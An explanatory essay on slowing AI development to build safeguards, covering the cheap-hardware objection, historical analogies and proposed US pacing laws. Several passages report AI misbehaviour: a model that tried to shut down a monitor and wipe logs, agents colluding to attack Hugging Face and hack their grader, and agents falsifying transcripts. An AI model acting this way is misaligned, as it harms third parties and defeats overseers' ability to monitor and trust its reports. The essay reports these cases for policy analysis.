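# Slowing AI and robotics to build in safeguards, and the spread of cheap hardware

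## The argument for slowing down and the objection from cheap hardware

In debates about governing artificial intelligence (AI), pacing means deliberately choosing how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. A pause halts some class of AI development completely for a period. People who favour pacing mostly want time to build safeguards. A safeguard is anything developers build into a system to keep it from causing harm, such as trained behaviour, a filter on its answers, a monitor that tracks its actions or, in a robot, a physical limit on force. One or more governments would set the pace, because competing developers would not. Critics usually reply that hardware keeps getting cheaper, so people outside any regulator's reach will build or run advanced systems anyway.

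Long before AI and robots existed, people hoped that engineers could build safety into them from the start. The best-known version of this hope comes from fiction that is unusually clear about what the hope depends on.

### Asimov's single manufacturer

In the linked short stories of *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) imagined robots that obey three Laws. A robot may not hurt a person or stand by while a person comes to harm. It must obey people unless doing so would break this First Law, and it must protect itself unless doing so would break either of the other two. Engineers build the Laws into the robot's "positronic brain", which is made of platinum and iridium. In the story "Evidence", the robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that nobody can construct such a brain without the Laws.

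Every robot gets the Laws because of how the industry works. In "Evidence", a politician named Quinn suspects that a candidate for mayor is a robot. He goes to U.S. Robots, the only company in the Solar System that makes positronic robots. The company leases its robots and never sells them, so it remains their owner and is responsible for what they do. (In "Robbie", which Asimov set decades earlier, a family could still buy a robot nursemaid outright, though a company engineer came twice a year to overhaul it.) The government watches the making of brains so closely that Lanning, the company's former head of research, rules out a secret one. But he concedes that someone who already had a brain and the right equipment could grow human skin over a plastic skeleton and finish a convincing humanoid in about two months. Quinn suggests that the brain may have been salvaged from an old robot that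 the company dismantled without destroying its brain.

Built-in rules reach every machine only if all production passes through a point where someone can insist on them. Asimov gives his world such a point and then shows how it can fail. In "Little Lost Robot" the government itself wants the safeguard weakened. Its researchers work near radiation, and the robots keep rushing in to rescue them, so it orders a few robots whose First Law lacks the clause against letting humans come to harm through inaction. The company agrees after the government offers it a fortune and threatens hostile legislation. To keep the change secret, the company leaves serial numbers off the entire model line, and when one of the altered robots hides among sixty-two normal ones, nobody can tell which it is. In "Escape!" a rival firm has a powerful thinking machine of its own. U.S. Robots holds the rival back through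 its basic patents on part of the brain's design, but patents are weak protection for public safety.

The stories also take for granted that a positronic brain is a physical object, which is convenient because anyone who wants a second one has to build it. Current AI models are computer files, which can be copied.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for a governing body looks like this:

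1. Safeguards take time to develop.
2. AI capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards for them.
3. Competing developers will not wait for safeguards on their own.
4. A body with authority can make every developer who matters wait.
5. So such a body should set the pace.

The claim that someone can make every developer wait tends to go unsaid. It is also the one for which Asimov needed a monopoly.

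The rest of the argument has recent support from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He also cited an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about the same conduct from more capable agents, and he thinks a swarm able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away. That timeline is one person's forecast. The incident is good evidence that safeguards failed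 at the level of capability AI had then reached, but weaker evidence about whether capabilities are growing faster than safeguards.

Amodei describes incentives that could discourage or encourage developers to wait on their own. He says commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) also describes how hiring can push the other way. Job candidates choose a company for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which suddenly take an interest in the practice. If this pressure were strong enough, no regulator would be needed, but Amodei still asks for legislation.

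Governments face the same problem. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Almost any lasting restraint would therefore need inspections that each side can trust.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if a body with enough authority existed, it would still have to decide when to act. David Collingridge described the difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, its harms are hard to foresee because few people have used it. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

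Interconnects' *The Collingridge Dilemma and Current Policy on Robots*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives an example of each half of the dilemma. Some American states wrote rules for delivery robots on wheels, but the rules did not cover Spot, the walking robot that Boston Dynamics later brought out. The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft show the opposite failure. They grew big in California while their legal position was still shaky, and a ballot measure later made their business legal.

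Amodei's change of mind about timing fits the early half fairly well. He thinks the 2023 proposals to slow AI made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to show the faults that safeguards must address. He compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, pacing extends the period when systems are strong enough to learn from and people can still change course.

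Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies flexible and take small steps, so that mistakes stay easy to correct. With AI, some mistakes may not be correctable at all. Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could undo them. A state that refuses inspections today might accept them later, and governments could reduce the political influence of AI companies. Tracking down chips that have already scattered would be difficult, and taking back a dangerous model after its release almost impossible. He also finds no reliable sign that would warn a government before it passed the point of no return, since nobody knows how much spread of hardware is too much, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He therefore wants governments to build the means of restraint now, while that is relatively easy, without committing to use them. This solves only part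 of the dilemma, because governments would still not know when to use them.

### The objection from cheap hardware

The reply to all this also has premises:

1. The hardware that AI needs keeps getting cheaper.
2. Once it is cheap enough, anyone can build an advanced system.
3. A regulator can bind only the people it can find.
4. So a regulator that slows the developers it can find does not slow AI. It changes who gets there first.

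Someone who accepts this objection in full can still agree that safeguards take time and that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards. Cheap hardware even strengthens the point about rivals who will not wait, because it adds to their number. The objection rejects an unstated premise, that a body with authority can make every developer who matters wait. According to the objector, there is no equivalent of U.S. Robots, and one becomes less likely each year.

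Amodei starts from much the same fact, that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, but he argues that this makes it more important for each of them to build carefully, and that carefully built systems can help defend against carelessly built ones. He agrees with the objector that a pause is infeasible, and also thinks it undesirable, but he doesn't think either is true of slowing down.

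The vaguest part of the objection is the phrase "build an advanced system". People use it for at least three different activities, and the hardware they require differs by a factor of thousands.

### Building a model, running a model, building a robot

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training is the expensive process of finding them. For a language model, a program has the model predict what comes next in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute is the amount of calculation involved, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Inference means running the finished model without changing its weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and run it. Some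 developers keep the weights on their own machines and only let the public send in questions. Others publish them, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. According to Barnett, training one may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, but the trained model runs on a few.

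The objection may one day apply to frontier models, but it does not today. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end chips. Those factories are the closest real equivalent to Asimov's manufacturer. Governments that control the supply of chips can influence who trains a model, but the chips contain no First Law, so whoever trains the model decides which safeguards it has.

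Barnett lists several developments that could remove this advantage. Chips spread through smuggling and ordinary trade. Researchers are getting better at splitting one training run across many small sites. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he writes, control through compute would probably become infeasible. That would be a large drop from 10,000. Cheaper chips give newcomers only limited help in competing at the frontier, because the leading companies buy the same chips and train larger models.

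The objection is much stronger for running a finished model. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett judges that if a dangerous model got out and was small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody yet knows how even a developer that never meant to publish them could prove to a suspicious rival that all the copies are gone. But current "reasoning" models do better when they run for longer on a problem, and if a model were dangerous only with very heavy use, that use might still need a large, visible cluster.

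Cheap hardware would defeat the case for slowing down if it could train a frontier model as well as run one. At present, nobody can run a frontier model at home until a developer has trained it in a large data centre and released the weights. Users whom a regulator cannot find therefore depend on a developer that it, or some other government, can find. If only another government can reach the developer, the problem of rivals returns. Cheap inference mainly changes the timing of control. Governments have to act before training, or at the latest before release, because they may not get another chance.

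A robot body's motors, sensors and frame do not require a data centre, and Lanning took it for granted that a private person could get one. But somebody has to build or buy each body, it can push or strike only what is within its reach, and its owner cannot send copies to a million strangers overnight. How much it can do depends on the model that controls it. In Asimov's stories, no private person could get the brain. Now, where a developer has released an open-weight model able to control a robot, people can download the brain, though someone still has to make the body.

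## What extra time would be used for

The value of a slowdown depends on what people would do with the extra months, and on whether they could finish the safeguards in time.

### How developers build in a safeguard

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, rewarding some answers and penalising others until the behaviour they want becomes usual. They can't write rules directly into it, as Asimov's engineers did when they put the Laws into each robot's brain, because nobody chooses a model's weights by hand or knows where among them a rule would go. Researchers call the aim of this training alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking.

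The work is slow because rewards often favour behaviour the developers did not intend. If a program grades a model's code by running tests on it, the model can earn the reward by writing good code or by tampering with the tests. Researchers call the tampering reward hacking. In *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei explains that Anthropic stopped telling models in training not to cheat. It now asks them to cheat whenever they can, because this helps the company understand its training environments. A model that cheats with permission can still see itself as good. Such a surprising fix would be hard to find without training models and watching what happens.

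*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates what careless training can do. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. They then asked it to write a hard mathematical proof while a monitor checked for one particular cheat. When the model could not find an honest proof, it tried to shut down the monitor and wipe the log. It tried to get around its restrictions in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the model the researchers started from. They built the trained model to misbehave, so the result is not evidence that models on sale act the same way. But it suggests that developers need to check their training environments thoroughly, and a large developer has many to check.

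A filter is usually a separate program that reads both requests and answers, and blocks any that look like misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. Its makers need examples of harmful requests and of harmless ones that resemble them, or the filter will block ordinary questions from biology students. They also have to fix it each time someone finds a wording that gets past it.

Some of the extra time would then go to testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants outside testers to examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Testers cannot just reuse last year's tests, because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is one way to address this. In an earlier essay, Amodei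 compared its goal to an accurate MRI scan and admitted that AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability. There has been some progress. In one Anthropic experiment, a red team planted a fault in a model and several blue teams worked out what was wrong, some of them with interpretability tools.

Outside checks take time because a company has to give outsiders access to its internal systems, and the outsiders have to learn how those systems work before they can notice that something is missing.

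No current method guarantees safe behaviour. Training makes bad behaviour rarer but does not rule it out, filters miss some cases, and tests can reveal faults but cannot prove there are none. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to exactly zero, though he thinks the right choices can make them very small.

### What Amodei wants the time for

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 (PBS NewsHour, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He had dismissed the 2023 proposals to slow down because researchers had so few serious faults to study that he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time.

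Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". In Ball's summary of the plan, Amodei would spend the time on alignment, interpretability, better tests and what he calls operational excellence, which covers monitoring agents, keeping them inside sealed test environments (sandboxes), and finding mistakes in training data and environments. He also wants the public to have time to debate how society should use AI.

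His figure of a year or two is a judgement, not based on an estimate of how long each piece of work would take. The incident that helped change his mind gives some idea of which pieces might be quick.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. A 91-page independent analysis came out the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI to prepare the analysis.

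*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI began on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and many of these agents looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to fool the program that scored their work, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how that program worked.

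Two of these failures, the impossible tasks and the leaking barrier between agents, were mundane, and a careful company could probably fix them within months. The agents' conduct is more worrying. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. Some also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is a problem for anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading transcripts.

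According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Safeguards added just before release would have come too late.

The investigation concentrated on a single week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, giving a personal view, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

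### A year or two, or thirty

The time needed depends on whether the main problem is mundane failures or the agents' conduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that if AI companies mainly need operational excellence and people who care about safety, Anthropic could probably manage it. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a post on an online forum, raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before, so hiring more researchers would not shorten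 it by much.

No one has yet aligned a system much more capable than people, so there is no finished work that could settle this. The incident supports Amodei's view to the extent that the failures were due to sloppiness. But the agents joined an attack they had described as wrong, and better sandboxes would not change that.

### When a delay is long enough

A simple model helps explain the disagreement. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous capability is *C* months away and adequate safeguards are *S* months away. If *S* is larger than *C*, the danger comes first. A slowdown cuts capability progress to a fraction *p* of its present speed, and it may also cut safety work to a fraction *q*. The capability then arrives after *C*/*p* months and the safeguards after *S*/*q*. The slowdown succeeds only if the safeguards are ready by the time the capability arrives.

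Take an invented case in which the capability is 12 months away and safeguards need 18.

| What happens | Capability arrives | Safeguards ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | month 12 | month 18 | 6 months late |
| Capability progress at half speed | month 24 | month 18 | 6 months early |
| The same, with safety work at 60% speed | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months late |
| Capability progress at 40%, safety work at 60% | month 30 | month 30 | just in time |

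Developing AI at half speed is less drastic than it sounds. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) put Anthropic's development at twice the previous year's speed, so halving it would return the company to roughly that earlier speed.

The third row is the main worry. Safety work might slow down too, because researchers need new models to study. *The Checklist*, an essay on AI safety from inside Anthropic, says that the ability to do safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. Amodei's own remark about bacteria implies the same thing. If researchers learned little from weak models in 2023, they may learn little from today's models about the dangers of much stronger ones. In the example, halving capability progress works only if safety research keeps at least 75% of its speed. If both slow down equally, the gap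 widens. At half speed, the safeguards arrive 12 months after the danger instead of six.

The 60% figure is made up, and the true one probably varies with the kind of work. Researchers can repair sandboxes and look for faulty training environments using the models they already have. They can also keep studying the internals of an existing model for a long time. Tests for abilities that no model has yet are harder to develop in advance.

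This affects when to slow down as well as how much. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sets out a fallback plan in case the world cannot agree on a global pause. The leading companies would delay their pause until they could do alignment research with models just short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). In the invented example, a pause that started today would have to last 10 months, with safety work at 60% speed throughout. A pause that started in month 12, with excellent models to study, might need only six. But the companies would have to stop just before reaching superintelligence, and Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous. They also may not have six months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects that Anthropic's lead over its competitors would give it less than one month.

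Amodei wants to use the extra time to find out where the danger lies, which nobody yet knows. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the sensible thing is to stop the car. He is right that slowing down doesn't guarantee safety, but the driver in his comparison does nothing useful with the extra time.

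The model is also too strict in treating safeguards as either ready or useless, since a half-finished safeguard may still prevent some accidents. If Lifland is right that the work takes many years, an extra year could lower the risk but could not make it very small.

### Wasted time, stored chips and postponed benefits

People could easily waste the time. Some could go to writing rules too early, and Amodei thinks laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the main risks. Companies could also slow down their models and put the spare months into products. Outsiders can check for this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give independent evaluators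 access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These measures would expose a company that spent the time on something else, but they would be much less useful for judging the quality of its safety research. Ball also objects that most of what companies learn this way stays within the companies, and the people who rely on the models never see it.

A second objection is that a pause may delay AI by less than its own length. If governments stop large training runs, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms, and developers can use all of these at once when the pause ends. Suppose, in the invented example, that developers stop for 12 months and then progress twice as fast because of the stockpile. They make the remaining 12 months of progress in six, so the capability arrives in month 18, six months later than it would have without the pause.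 Safety work would have to run at full speed throughout to finish in time, and researchers would have few intermediate models to learn from because capabilities would advance in one large jump.

This is a good argument against a pause that ends suddenly. It is weaker against pacing, because developers who keep training in smaller steps have less to catch up on, and researchers can study each step. A government could also limit the size of the first training runs after a pause. Companies would probably order fewer chips if they could not use them for training, though they would still want many to run existing models for customers.

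The hardest objection to answer is that pacing postpones benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the date matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, people who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay. Rao (2026) replies in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", meaning that pacing brings the benefits sooner in the end. That is plausible if a serious accident would set the whole field back, but nobody can show it in advance. A more practical reply is that frontier AI is only one of the things that determine how fast medicine advances. Amodei says a new drug typically spends seven to eight years passing through the regulators, and he wants to shorten this. Faster approval could make up some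 or all of a year lost at the frontier. Some patients would still lose out, and anyone who favours pacing has to argue that the reduction in risk justifies this.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have previously stopped dangerous work to make it safer. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Other biologists objected in 1971, and Berg postponed the experiment.

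In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Researchers complied, as far as anyone knows. From 24 to 27 February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. The rules required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous and prohibited a few altogether. On 23 June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded.

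As a safeguard, participants at Asilomar wanted a weakened strain of *E. coli* that would die if it escaped. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, produced one in about a year by breeding bacteria that needed nutrients they would not find in the human gut. The moratorium had already ended by then, but some of the riskier experiments had to wait until the NIH had approved such a strain. This meant that no one had to guess beforehand how long to delay them.

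Some of the conditions that made the 1974 pause work also apply to AI. Few organisations can train a frontier model, just as few laboratories could do the new experiments then, and the people closest to the work are again among those warning about it. A slowdown could also be narrow. Berg's letter did not apply to most of biology, and pacing AI would leave people free to use existing models.

Other conditions do not hold for AI. In 1974 the researchers were mostly academics who depended on public grants, and hardly any companies stood to lose money. AI companies have investors, and their rivals include companies in other countries. The biologists also knew roughly what safeguards they needed, because laboratories had handled dangerous germs for decades. AI developers know roughly what they need for sandboxes, but not for alignment. The biologists never found out how well their safeguards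 worked against a real threat, because the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than they had feared. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979.

Above all, Curtiss could weaken his bacteria without doing any of the experiments that Berg's letter had asked people to postpone, so the pause did not slow the safety work. Some alignment research, by contrast, needs the models that an AI slowdown would delay.

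## How a government could set the pace, and whether rivals would follow

The NIH could impose rules on biologists because it funded their research. AI companies fund their own, so a government that wants to slow them needs another way to make them comply. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask it to start using them. In a statement on the letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

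Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the possible tools by what they act on. Input limits cut the resources, mainly compute, that companies use to make AI more capable. Safety gates are standards that companies must meet before going further. Speed limits cap progress over a given period, and Leicht would combine them with the other tools. He also separates pacing from safety law, because a government could slow AI to let legislators and cyberdefenders keep up without telling anyone how to make a model safe.

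### Testing, and evaluators inside the company

Mandatory testing is the mildest proposal. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then run their own tests. The tests would delay a model only while they run, unless the model fails and someone has the power to act on the result.

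A test required only before release would have missed the internal prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company could still try to evade the tests by making many small updates, none of which counts as a new model, or by training a model to do well on tests the company knows are coming.

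Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. The evaluators are there all the time, so nothing has to trigger their work. They don't delay anything themselves, but without them a government would have to take a company's word that it was obeying the other rules. Anthropic committed to this step in September 2026 and has since begun working with such evaluators. The White House has advocated similar steps for the whole industry and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company can influence an auditor it hires more easily than a supervisor the government sends, because it can hire a different auditor the next year. Leicht also doubts that embedded evaluators could tell whether things were going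 safely once AI systems were rapidly building their own successors.

### The power to say no

The US government has already stopped models from reaching customers. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

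If the government blocks only a model's release, the company can still use the model internally to help build its successor. The company loses sales, but capabilities may advance almost as fast as before. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block training and internal use too, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable, because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

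A government could make the judgement explicit by setting a ceiling on risk. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the example of requiring a company to keep the existential risk it imposes below 1% per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. A year at that ceiling would add up to about 11%, which few people would accept from any other industry. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and companies would have a reason to use safer methods even if they were slower. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if a government runs it well, but they would introduce it last, because it needs the most preparation and because an incompetent or malicious government could easily abuse figures that depend so much on opinion. Companies could also abuse them by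 looking for a lenient assessor.

### Making the next model wait

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better AI models. Amodei points out that it comes in degrees. For years companies have used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, and that one the next, with no person involved or able to understand what was happening. To stop companies from getting that far, he wants to make them wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait.

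The wait would apply only to using the model in capabilities research. The company could still sell it in the meantime if no other rule prevented that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest a wait of about nine months instead. A further reason they give for keeping new models out of research is that a misaligned one could sabotage the work or train its successor to share its aims.

A waiting period would be hard to verify. A company's staff could run the new model on computers that no evaluator knew about, or have it do research and call the work testing. They could also train an older model on the new model's answers and use the older model instead. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule that never mentions compute requires a reliable account of how the company uses its compute.

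### Limits on compute and on capability

If a government had that account, it could also limit the compute directly. *How to pace the US frontier* offers, as a stopgap, a blunt version that would make companies use all their compute to serve customers, which amounts to a pause. The next option would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of its safety research, with few exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. A company would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research if its rivals could read it.

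Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how an AI company could account for its computing. The company would log each job, including its chip-hours, who ran it, and the code or model involved. It would convert the different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by whether they could improve capabilities. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those classed as unable to improve capabilities, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, the share of compute going to capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

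Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not stop a company determined to cheat, which could use compute outside the audited system or misclassify its projects. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the company's total, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

Compute caps also loosen over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the pace steady. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues propose that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the limits accordingly, keeping some of the tests private so that companies could not train for them. A regulator could instead limit capability directly, but it would often discover that a company had broken the limit only after the company had built the model.

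In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project think a compute cap is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, since the cap slows companies immediately and the waiting period has longer-lasting benefits. Leicht worries that a frightened government will use whatever method is available. He expects it to shut down a company or two or ban new models if nobody has worked out a better method by then.

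### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law yet. Three federal ones were under discussion at the start of December 2026:

| Proposal | Status | Who tests models | Power to stop a model | Control of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Revised in November | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
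| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Newly introduced | Independent organisations | Approval needed before release | No direct limit |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Regulator can limit growth in capabilities or inputs |

Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. But a September draft by Senate negotiators would have overridden them, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The new version of the FRONTIER Act also recognises recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

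The SAFE AI Act comes closest to real pacing, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face limits on growth until the middle of 2028. Amodei says a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months of September 2026. By then, the only part of the act in force would be the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model. The sponsors were still asking for comments when they published their outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

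Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills.

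California may move sooner. In December, legislators there introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One bill, SB 27, combines a compute cap with a waiting period and would apply from 1 April 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). It would cover only developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and his co-authors, who are not neutral because they advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development. To meet the April date, the legislature would have to pass the bill in less than four months.

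### How six weeks becomes two or three days

So far, the clearest delays are ones a company has imposed on itself. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

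The AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic delayed only one training run. Its researchers could keep testing new methods and improving existing models, and the run can use what they have learned when it starts, though they lose six weeks of help from the new model.

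That loss may be small even when the delay is long, if the old model is nearly as useful as the new one. In a simplified calculation, suppose the delay lasts *D* days and research with the old model goes at a fraction *r* of the speed it would reach with the new one. After *D* days the researchers have done *rD* days' worth of work, so they are *D*(1 − *r*) days behind. With a delay of 42 days and *r* at 0.94, they are about two and a half days behind. The value 0.94 was chosen to match the project's answer, which comes from a much more elaborate model.

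A waiting period can delay AI progress by more than its own length, because it applies again to each new model. If every generation doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would add 30 days of delay per generation, or 120 days over four generations. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar total by running the AI Futures Project's model.

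| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
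| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" |

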